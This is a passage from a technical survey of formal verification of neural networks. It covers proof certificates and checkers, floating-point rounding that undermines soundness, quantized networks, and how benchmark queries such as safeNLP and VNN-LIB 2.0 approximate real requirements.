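Even a counterexample can be disputed when it lies close to a constraint's limit. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the query's constraints by a small tolerance. In the running example, such a competition could accept an input just outside the square whose output is slightly above the true maximum of 2. One tool could then prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it.

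The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compare the result with the output condition:

- If the output meets the condition for a violation exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" receives a penalty.
- If the output misses the condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools.
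- If the output misses by more, the answer is incorrect.

Suppose a query asks whether y can reach 2.00005. It cannot, but a tool that submits the point (1, 1), where y = 2, gets full points because it misses by only 0.00005. A tool that answers "holds" also gets full points. Ladner and colleagues describe this scoring rule as a compromise, since ONNX Runtime also rounds and may disagree with the real-number network near a limit.

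### Proofs that a small program can check

Developers of SAT solvers faced the same problem of trust and responded by making the solvers output proofs. A simple program called a proof checker confirms each proof, so the solver can remain large and complicated and only the checker has to be correct. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural network verifiers need this approach because they are usually too complex to be verified.

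The proof of a "holds" answer can be the search tree itself. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its two cases, and each leaf includes evidence that its case contains no violation. Isac and colleagues base that evidence on Farkas' lemma. In the form they use, if a set of linear equations has no solution within the variables' limits, then some weighted sum of the equations also has no solution within those limits. The weights are called a Farkas certificate.

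To prove the limit of 2.5 in the running example, the verifier assumes y ≥ 2.5 and refutes three cases. In the case where both neurons are active, h1 = z1 and h2 = z2. Adding these equations to those for z1, z2 and y, each with weight 1, cancels everything except

y − 2·x1 = 0.

But y is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5. The other two cases work the same way:

| Case | Weighted sum of the equations | Smallest possible left side |
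|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y − h1 − h2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | y − 2·x1 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | y − h2 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 |

The first case also needs the limit h2 ≤ 2, which no equation provides directly. The proof includes it as a lemma, which holds because z2 = x1 − x2 is at most 2 and a ReLU's output cannot exceed a positive upper limit on its input. The checker accepts only a fixed list of such rules.

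To check the proof, the checker only has to walk through the tree. At each branching point, it confirms that the two branches cover both cases of a ReLU. At each leaf, it recomputes the weighted sum and its smallest possible value. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the weights. If rounding made them slightly wrong, some variables will not quite cancel, but the limits on those variables keep the remainder small, well below a margin of 0.5.

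A verifier may tighten the limits on its variables thousands of times during a search, and recording every step would make proofs enormous. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of weights for each variable, one for its current upper limit and one for its current lower limit. When a limit changes, they update its weights so that the new limit can still be derived from the original limits. Limits that come from a ReLU rule still need separate lemmas.

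A version of Marabou that produces checkable proofs returned "holds" on 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 queries. The other 97 proofs passed completely. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic, then proved each of the 77 rejected leaves in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even where its proofs were wrong.

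Producing the proofs increased running time by 5.7 percent on average, and checking them took 66.5 percent less time than solving the queries. The real slowdown is greater, because Isac and colleagues had to turn off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the checker would miss an error made at that stage.

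### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and has not been proven correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This let them prove that the new checker accepts only valid certificates.

The extra certainty makes checking slower. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version that lets users choose between faster data structures and ones that Imandra has verified. Users can also accept parts of a proof without checking them, which saves time but weakens the guarantee.

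Shorter proofs help too. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that verifiers record many intermediate lemmas, which makes the proofs extremely large. Its best method reduced proof size by an average of 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent. No method is likely to keep every proof short, because guaranteeing short proofs for all true properties would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

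### Proofs from faster verifiers

Marabou's Farkas certificates do not help users of α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, which can verify larger networks. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by NeuralSAT's developers Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, introduced a proof format that both tools can produce. It records which neurons are active or inactive at each leaf but leaves out the Farkas weights. For the running example, the proof would list the three cases but not the weighted sums that refute them.

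The checker, APTPchecker, first confirms that the cases form a complete tree. It then writes each case as a mixed-integer program and uses Gurobi to confirm that the case has no solution. APTPchecker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

Duong and colleagues tested APTPchecker on 400 queries whose properties hold, using 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons. With a limit of 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together, NeuralSAT and APTPchecker completed 363 queries. Marabou and its own checker completed 70, including one of the 200 queries about convolutional networks. Marabou's verifier is also slower than NeuralSAT, so the difference is not all due to the checkers.

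The two faster verifiers produced different kinds of proofs:

| Verifier | Leaves per proof, mean (median) | Undecided neurons, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 (36) | 601 (545) |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 (180) | 414 (179) |

NeuralSAT's proofs have fewer leaves, but Gurobi has to solve a harder problem at each leaf. APTPchecker confirmed 93.7 to 99.4 percent of the proofs across two configurations of each verifier.

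These proofs offer less protection than Farkas certificates. APTPchecker would catch a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA, because it doesn't use the verifier's bounds to refute a case. But it relies on Gurobi at every leaf, and the attack by Zombori and colleagues exploited errors in this kind of solver. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against such errors. They also tested the checker with an automated tool that explored possible paths through the code, but only up to a certain depth.

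Another approach is to prove the property for a simplified, or abstract, network and also prove that the result carries over to the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher et al., 2025) outlines such proofs. They are meant to be more compact and to allow an optimization that existing proof methods require users to turn off, but the work is still in progress.

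### Which translations can produce proofs

Checkable proofs are easiest to produce when the translation reduces a ReLU network to linear cases. Marabou's logical search already produces them. A mixed-integer solver could attach Farkas certificates to its search tree, but the proof would also have to justify every cutting plane and simplification. A verifier that uses linear bound propagation could record the slopes α and multipliers β it used at each leaf, so that a checker could recompute the bound without searching for good values again.

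For polynomial equations, the proof is instead an identity, like the one in the running example whose terms add up to −1. A checker only has to expand it and confirm that the squares and weights have the right form. But semidefinite solvers return rounded coefficients, so someone must first convert them into exact fractions that satisfy the identity.

Results are harder to check for curved activation functions and closed loops. The proofs by Isac and colleagues cover only piecewise-linear functions, which excludes the sigmoid and tanh. For a closed loop, a flowpipe checker would have to confirm the error interval of every Taylor model at every time step, so it would repeat much of the original analysis and be much more complex than a checker for Farkas certificates.

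The competition does not yet require proofs for "holds" answers, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

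## Does a proof about the real-number network hold for the software that runs?

An error-free verifier can still prove a property that the deployed network violates, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. The rounded result also depends on the hardware and software that run the network.

### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) fits exactly, but just above that only even numbers do. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore rounds to 2²⁴, and calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps 53 binary digits, the same calculation gives 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1 in both formats.

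With one more term, three orders give three different 32-bit answers. The true sum is 2:

| Order of additions | 32-bit result |
|---|---|
| ((2²⁴ + 1) + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 |
| (2²⁴ + 1) + (1 − 2²⁴) | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + (1 + 1) | 2 |

A neuron with 1,000 inputs adds up 1,000 products. A graphics processor divides these among many threads and then combines their partial sums. If it combines them as the threads finish, the order of addition can change between runs on the same machine. The division of work can also change with the processor model, the software version and the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (2025) also lists scheduling and kernel fusion, which merges several steps of a network into one, as causes of variation.

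Verifiers usually receive networks in a format called ONNX. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that this format does not fix the order of arithmetic operations either. Cordeiro and colleagues add that ONNX has no formal semantics and that its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence with no formula.

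These differences are usually tiny. In the running example, the true maximum of y is 2. Take x1 = 1 and x2 = 5/2²⁶, about 0.00000007. In 32-bit arithmetic, h1 rounds up to about 1.00000012 and h2 to about 0.99999994. If the hardware also does the last addition in 32-bit arithmetic, y rounds to exactly 2. If it does that addition in 64-bit arithmetic, y is about 2.00000006. The condition y ≤ 2 therefore holds for the real-number network and the all-32-bit deployment, but fails for the deployment with the 64-bit addition. The limit of 2.5 is safe in both deployments because it leaves a margin of 0.5.

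### An increasing function that decreases

Rounding can also break properties that a verifier takes for granted. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is a cheaper substitute for the sigmoid. In real arithmetic it never decreases, but Manino and colleagues give two neighboring inputs for which the 32-bit version does:

| | x = 15 | x = 15.00000286 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + x, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| 1 + x, rounded | 16 | 16.00000381 |
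| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign, 32-bit | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

Floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so the second denominator has to round, and it rounds up. That lowers the quotient more than the increase in x raises it.

Verifiers often bound an increasing function by evaluating it only at the two ends of an interval. For SoftSign between these two inputs, this method would give a lower bound of 0.9375, but the deployed function falls below that bound.

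### Turning small errors into false proofs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to systematically refute a complete verifier's proofs using floating-point errors. They took images that MIPVerify had certified and darkened each one until the verifier could only just certify it. Then they searched the allowed changes for an image that the software running the network would classify differently.

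They did this for 32 handwritten digits and 32 color photographs, using five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had "proved". Winograd convolution, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82, and each of the other four accounted for 8 to 18.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so 82 out of 320 is not an error rate for ordinary ones. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but, because its bounds are looser, none of the darkened versions. However, Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN give a false proof when they were free to choose the network's weights. They reject the simple remedy of proving robustness to slightly larger changes than necessary, because the weights can amplify rounding errors and no fixed safety margin is large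 enough for every network.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the risk for ordinary networks. The certifier it tests computes in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. On three image classifiers, a search around ordinary test images found no false certificates at the usual sizes of change, and found some only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

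Murray then altered the networks so that large numbers nearly cancel in the last layer. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were now false. For color photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent, were false. Rounding is therefore a small danger in these ordinary networks but a serious one in a network from an untrusted source. A verifier that models only real arithmetic can't distinguish the two kinds of network.

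### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network despite the verifier's own rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, whatever order of operations and precision the deployment uses.

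Rounding every interval outward, as in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, achieves theoretical soundness. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ shows why that is not enough for practical soundness. Suppose the deployed network calculates it from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic and gets 0:

| Verifier's calculation | Interval | Contains the exact value, 1? | Contains the deployed value, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
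| 32-bit, left to right | 0 to 2 | yes | yes |
| 32-bit, subtraction first | 1 to 1 | yes | no |
| 64-bit, any order | 1 to 1 | yes | no |

Outward rounding guarantees practical soundness if the verifier performs the same operations as the deployed network, in the same order and precision. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the inputs to an operation lie within their intervals, the deployed network's result lies within the output interval. This argument fails when the order or precision differs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic and its variants can then be theoretically sound but not practically sound. A more precise verifier does not help, as the last row of the table shows.

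Szász and colleagues also tested ten verifier configurations on networks whose behavior depended on the order or precision of the deployed arithmetic, and all ten missed the behavior that appeared only in deployment. As in the table, a small term was kept in the verifier's calculation but lost in the deployed one, or the reverse. DeepPoly and DeepZ failed too, although they had passed the earlier test that exploited errors inside mixed-integer solvers. The result shows that no tested verifier is practically sound. It does not show how often ordinary networks are affected, because these networks were designed to cause the failures.

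Practical soundness is difficult because a network has so many possible deployments. Even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, so a verifier cannot check each one separately.

### Following the deployed order exactly

The most direct response is to find out the order in which the deployed network adds numbers and use the same order in the verifier. *TAO* mentions a tool, FPRev, that works out this order without looking inside the software. Engineers can also force a fixed order by using reproducible versions of the network's operations, though these make the network slower and take work to build.

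The resulting proof covers only one combination of hardware and software, and producing it rules out most of the techniques that make verifiers effective. DeepPoly and CROWN work backward from the output and multiply the weights of different layers together, which the deployed network never does. Jia and Rinard note that verifiers also commonly merge a layer whose ReLUs are always active with the next layer.

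Plain interval propagation can follow the order in which the deployed software does its arithmetic. It takes little more computation than running the network twice, so it can be run even on large networks. But its bounds are loose, and it will rarely prove anything about a large network not trained for interval analysis.

### Adding an error margin

A verifier can instead allow for the worst rounding error that any order of execution could cause. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) does this in GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly replaces every coefficient in its linear bounds with an interval wide enough to cover all rounding modes and orders of execution. The intervals double the memory GPUPoly needs and more than double the number of operations.

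Murray's method keeps the margin separate from the bounds. It starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two class scores can change in the real-number network. The deployed network has no such constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore certifies an example against changes of size ε only if, for every other class,

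lead > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

The lead is the gap between the winning score and the other class's score, as the deployed network computes it for the example. E₁ accounts for the possibility that rounding exaggerated this lead, and E₂ for the possibility that rounding reduces it at some changed input.

To calculate these margins, the method follows the largest possible error from layer to layer:

new error = α × old error + β

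Here α is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an incoming error, and β is the rounding error the layer adds. For a neuron with n inputs, the relative error in each product is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. This limit holds for any order of addition. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

For the running example, these formulas show that a 32-bit deployment always stays within about 0.0000012 of the real-number network, so the limit of 2.5 holds for any order of additions.

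Murray tested the method on classifiers trained to have small Lipschitz constants. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for four of the six:

| Task | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case margins | 32-bit, measured margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
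| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The measured margins come from running each example in 64-bit arithmetic as well, and using the results to replace some of the worst-case estimates.

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes more from the task than from the network. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and these images are large compared with the changes allowed. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters, even with worst-case margins.

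This approach does not require very small networks. The image classifiers had 8 to 12 hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons, and the smallest had 216,000 parameters. After an initial calculation of at most a few minutes for each network, certifying an input took milliseconds on a laptop. However, wider layers need larger margins. On the physics task, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although using measured margins recovered about four-fifths of that loss.

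GPUPoly's margins grow faster because it adds an allowance for rounding error to every product in its analysis. Murray compared the two methods by the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified. Even a version of GPUPoly that underestimated 32-bit rounding kept only 1.3 to 70 percent of its real-arithmetic result on four of the five image classifiers, though it kept 99.6 percent on digits. Murray's method kept 76.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3 percent on the other four. The networks were trained in a way that favored Murray's method, so the results may differ on other networks.

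Low precision limits certification more than network size does. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the bound on relative error is about 0.005 percent in 32-bit arithmetic but 47 percent in 16-bit arithmetic, and neither tool could certify anything at 16 bits. Murray's theory also excludes sigmoid and tanh, which round their outputs, and does not cover fused operations or special-purpose hardware.

### Putting rounding into a mixed-integer program

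A mixed-integer program can represent rounding by giving each operation an error variable. In the running example, z1 = x1 + x2 would become z1 = x1 + x2 + e1, with e1 between about −0.00000012 and 0.00000012. The solver then looks for the worst combination of inputs and errors.

The program grows with the number of arithmetic operations instead of the number of neurons, unless it uses one larger error variable for a whole weighted sum. The errors are also smaller than common solver tolerances, so an ordinary solver's own rounding could obscure them. Jia and Rinard considered solvers that calculate with exact fractions, but expected them to be too slow for networks. They thought solvers with outward rounding were more practical, as long as every step in building the program also rounded outward.

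According to Murray, the verifier FMIPVerify uses mixed-integer programming and is sound for floating-point networks. Its tests used digit and clothing images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. MIPVerify, which ignores rounding in the network, handled full-size images and networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

### Using whole numbers

Another response is to change the deployed network so that the order of additions no longer matters. A quantized network stores its weights and activations as small integers, often with 8 bits or fewer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* gives the basic formula for the real value each integer represents, which is to subtract an optional offset from the integer and multiply the result by a scale factor. With a scale of 0.01 and no offset, a weight of 0.3137 becomes the integer 31, which represents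 0.31.

Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 32-bit integer arithmetic, in any order. Overflow can make the result depend on the order. If hardware replaces every total above 127 with 127, then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 when computed from left to right and 100 if the subtraction comes first. Designers avoid this by adding in a wider format than the one they use to store the weights.

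Jia and Rinard describe a version that still runs on floating-point hardware. If all weights and activations are multiples of 1/8, every product is a multiple of 1/64. As long as the accumulated error stays below 1/128, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 1/64 removes the error, so every deployment gives the same answer.

The quantized network is a different function from the original, so a proof about the original does not apply to it. The verifier has to represent the rounding between layers exactly. A mixed-integer program can round v down using an integer variable q and the condition q ≤ v < q + 1. Mistry, Saha and Biswas present a mixed-integer encoding that follows the integer arithmetic bit by bit in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. This encoding solved more queries than SMT solvers that represent each number as a string of bits,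 and took about a tenth of the time on queries both could solve.

The exact encoding limits network size because rounding affects every neuron. A stable ReLU, which needs no whole-number variable in a real-number network, may still need one for rounding in a quantized network. Training a network to have few unstable neurons therefore helps less when the network is quantized.

In theory, quantization does not make verification fundamentally harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete when the number format is fixed. An earlier result had shown PSPACE-hardness, which suggests a harder problem, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute that result to its richer conditions, which can refer to individual bits, rather than to quantization itself.

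### Verifying the code

The most literal approach is to translate the network into a program and give the program to a software verifier. These tools already model 32-bit arithmetic exactly, because they have to find rounding and overflow bugs in ordinary software. Manino and colleagues used two converters that turn networks into C code for microcontrollers, and this code fixes the order of every operation.

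They built 912 queries with known answers, including single functions such as SoftSign, individual layers, and complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property held in 450 queries and failed in 462. Eight software verifiers had 900 seconds of processor time for each query. These four gave the most correct answers:

| Verifier | Correct | False violations | False "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
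| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |

CBMC's errors are less dangerous than PeSCo's, because running the program exposes a false counterexample. Many of CBMC's errors came from functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifier did not have. For the 180 queries that use such functions, adding one library's code removed almost all the wrong answers from CBMC. It slightly reduced the number of queries ESBMC solved, because the solver then had more code to analyze. (Manino and colleagues also help develop ESBMC, but made no changes to it for this comparison.)

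Network size is the main limitation. ESBMC solved 124 of the 201 queries about single functions and layers, but only 38 of the 711 about complete networks. In one group of networks with two hidden layers, most of the queries ESBMC solved involved layers of just four neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 queries about controllers with 64 to 256 neurons per layer. No tool solved any of the 35 queries about networks that estimate probability densities.

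Some queries came from the neural network verification competition, where other tools had found counterexamples. For 2 of the 208 properties with known violations, none of these counterexamples violated the property in the C version. So a "violated" answer about the real-number network, like a "holds" answer, may not apply to the deployed network.

Progress on these queries has been uneven. An early version of the benchmark exposed a bug that had caused most of ESBMC's wrong answers, and the 2024 release gave none, down from 295. The 2025 release answered 231 queries correctly and 10 incorrectly. The 2026 release made no errors but answered only 114 correctly.

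## What is lost between the requirement people have and the query a solver receives?

A verifier accepts conditions on a network's numerical inputs and outputs, so somebody has to translate the requirement as well as the network. In the third ACAS Xu property, for example, "straight ahead" became "within 0.06 radians of dead ahead", so the proof does not cover an intruder at 0.07 radians. Checking the proof doesn't show whether 0.06 was the right number, because the proof checker receives the same query as the verifier.

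An aircraft's position is already a number, but nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures of a stop sign. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is local robustness around each image in a data set. The traffic-sign benchmark in the verification competition has 45 queries, covering five sizes of pixel change around three photographs for each of three networks. Even if every property held, the proofs would not cover a sign photographed from another angle.

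### Three steps to a full proof

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the full proof into three steps. Take a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. One program turns the user's message into a list of numbers, a network classifies the list, and ordinary code chooses the reply. The steps are then:

1. The network classifies every list of numbers in some region as a question about the chatbot's identity.
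2. If so, the conversion program and the network together recognize every message that asks this question.
3. If so, the chatbot always gives the required answer.

A neural network verifier proves only the first step. The second step is difficult because the network works on continuous numbers, many of which represent nothing in the original problem. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

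Suppose a network's input x is the answer to a yes-or-no question, encoded as 0 or 1. A query can state "x = 0 or x = 1", but every "or" adds cases for the solver. The common shortcut is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows impossible answers such as 0.97. If the solver proves that the property holds over this range, it holds for both real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not mean that it fails for either of them.

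The competition's MetaRoom benchmark has the same limitation. It requires a robot to recognize an object while its camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimeter. The query gives each pixel the range of values it takes during the movement. The resulting box contains every image the camera could take, along with many it could not, such as one with every pixel at the top of its range.

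### Changing the network to fit the query

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's query format, could describe only one network with one input list and one output list. Benchmark designers who needed more than that often changed the network instead. Ladner and colleagues collected the designers' descriptions, which show that some of these changes affect the meaning of a proof much more than others.

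In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how to run a grid for a given demand. Its predictions must come close to satisfying the physical and safety constraints, such as the limit on the power each line carries. Some constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so the designers attached a second component that calculates how much each prediction violates the constraints. The query limits that component's output.

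Attaching the formulas still verifies the original network, because they only measure its predictions. The original network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, which have an exact linear translation. The formulas add curves that have no such translation, so this workaround keeps the requirement but rules out some exact methods. The designers also adjusted the permitted violation according to whether a simple attack could easily exceed it, so the tolerance used in a proof may differ from the one a grid operator would choose.

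The aircraft-taxiing benchmark needs a condition that relates outputs to inputs. Its designers had approximated a controller with linear formulas, one for each region, and wanted to prove that the controller's output stays within a margin of the formula for that region. They added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, then a linear layer that combines the inputs and outputs. The same method works for the condition y ≥ 2·x1 in the running example. Copying x1 to the output lets a new last layer compute y − 2·x1, and the query only has to require that this number never be negative. The added layers don't change y.

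The same benchmark also contains a more serious substitution. The real controller steers using camera images, but the query's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network, the generator, turns these four numbers into an image for the controller. A proof covers the original controller, but only for images the generator can produce. It does not apply to a wet taxiway that looks different from all of those images.

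A learned index predicts where a database has stored a record. The original uses a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers had little or no support for this switch, so the designers replaced the tree with one larger network trained to do the whole job. A proof that this network's prediction error stays within limits does not apply to the tree, which has different weights and can make different errors.

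Other benchmarks contain similar substitutes. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network. A quadrotor stability benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. These are reasonable ways to test verifiers, but the results don't show that anyone has verified the original systems.

### Sentences as boxes

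The competition's safeNLP benchmark applies verification to text. One of its two data sets contains variations on the question "Are you a robot?", and the other contains medical questions that a chatbot may need to recognize to avoid giving harmful advice. The designers varied each relevant sentence by adding typos, editing words and having a language model rephrase it. They used Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents sentences as lists of numbers, to turn the results into points in a 30-dimensional space, then drew the smallest box around each sentence's points. For each query, a solver must determine whether a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies every point in a box correctly.

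A proof covers every point in the box, but it doesn't cover rewordings of the question that Sentence-BERT maps outside the box. The box also contains a huge number of points that correspond to no sentence. A 30-dimensional box has more than a billion corners, even if the designers drew it around only a handful of sentences.

Sentence-BERT has no inverse that turns an arbitrary point back into a sentence. In 2026, tools found violations in 662 of safeNLP's 1,080 queries. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that the network misclassifies, but there may be no message a user could type that produces those numbers. A result of "holds" for MetaRoom at least covers every image the camera could take within the chosen range of movement, whereas neither "holds" nor "violated" for safeNLP shows whether the network classifies every rewording of a sentence correctly.

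The safeNLP designers had measured this problem with colleagues. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, generated about 144,500 new rewordings of the identity questions and 11,200 of the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside at least one box. They compared boxes drawn around rewordings with cubes of a fixed size centered on the original sentences. The table shows their results for ordinarily trained networks and ERAN, a verifier that uses abstract domains such as DeepPoly:

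| Regions | Identity: regions proved | Identity: rewordings inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes 0.01 wide | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes 0.1 wide | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

In the first row, ERAN proved nearly all the medical cubes, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings. Someone who looked only at the proof rate would choose these cubes, even though the proofs are almost useless. Making a cube ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, which explains why the larger cubes contain far more sentences and are much harder to prove.

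Boxes fitted to the rewordings are a better compromise, and training the networks on these boxes helps further. After this training, Marabou proved 45 percent of the identity boxes and α,β-CROWN proved 88 percent of the medical ones. Casadio and colleagues call the 47.67 percent encouraging because the boxes fill only a tiny fraction of the space the sentences occupy.

However, that figure probably overstates how many real questions the proofs cover. It counts every box, including those that no verifier could prove. The test rewordings also came partly from the same generators that shaped the boxes. For the identity questions, the rewordings were all typos and small word edits, such as "Are you a rboot?", yet more than half fell outside every box. A question phrased in a completely new way may be even less likely to fall inside one.

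A box can also contain sentences that should not share its label. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a user's message saying they like chatting to a human and asking whether the chatbot is one. One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If this sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

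### VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 also had no formal definition, so different tools accepted different versions of it. Descriptions of it disagree. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic conditions among the things it could not express, while Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one.

Version 2.0 has an exact grammar and allows several networks in one query. It can therefore express monotonicity, the requirement that raising an input never lowers the output. In the running example, raising x1 raises both z1 and z2, so y can never fall. The query looks for a violation using two copies of the network:

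```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

This extract omits the version number and the limits on the inputs. Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x1. The last three lines describe two inputs that differ only in x1, where the input with the larger x1 gives the smaller output.

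Previously, the person writing the query had to merge both copies of the network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one engineers deploy, and that merging prevents the solver from reusing one copy's bounds in the other. The line "equal-to f" indicates that the solver can reuse them. A similar declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after quantization. Queries can also place conditions on hidden neurons and on networks with several inputs or outputs.

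The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as if it computed with real numbers. An author who uses it acknowledges that the deployed network may behave differently. For a result about rounded arithmetic, the author can write "float32" instead, but the exact meaning of that query remains open as long as ONNX lacks a formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a network format must define and leave the definitions to the format. They checked the consistency of their own part in Agda, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

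The new format makes some of the workarounds unnecessary. A condition can now relate outputs directly to inputs, as the taxiing benchmark requires, and can multiply variables. It still cannot contain a sine or cosine, so the power-grid designers would need their extra component. The format also does not help with the image generator or the sentence boxes, where the difficulty is in describing the inputs.

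Adoption has been quick. In 2026, all 24 main-track benchmarks in the competition came in both versions, and four extended-track benchmarks, with 50 queries each, existed only in the new one. Tools fell back on the old version when they did not support a feature.

### A programming-language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that better solvers alone will not close these gaps, because people lack a language for stating the whole requirement. They compare a one-line mathematical definition of local robustness with its VNN-LIB 1.0 version, which takes a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs. The person writing the query must also convert the requirement by hand from "every input is safe" to "find an unsafe input". Errors in such a file are easy to make and hard to see. Version 2.0 still has no way to write "for every input" or to constrain a whole list of numbers at once,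 so it suits programs that generate queries better than people who write them.

Engineers often train a network to meet a requirement before they verify it, which adds another translation because they write the requirement separately for each purpose. Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers have found mismatches between the two versions even for simple robustness conditions. A network can then do well on the version used in training and fail the one the verifier checks.

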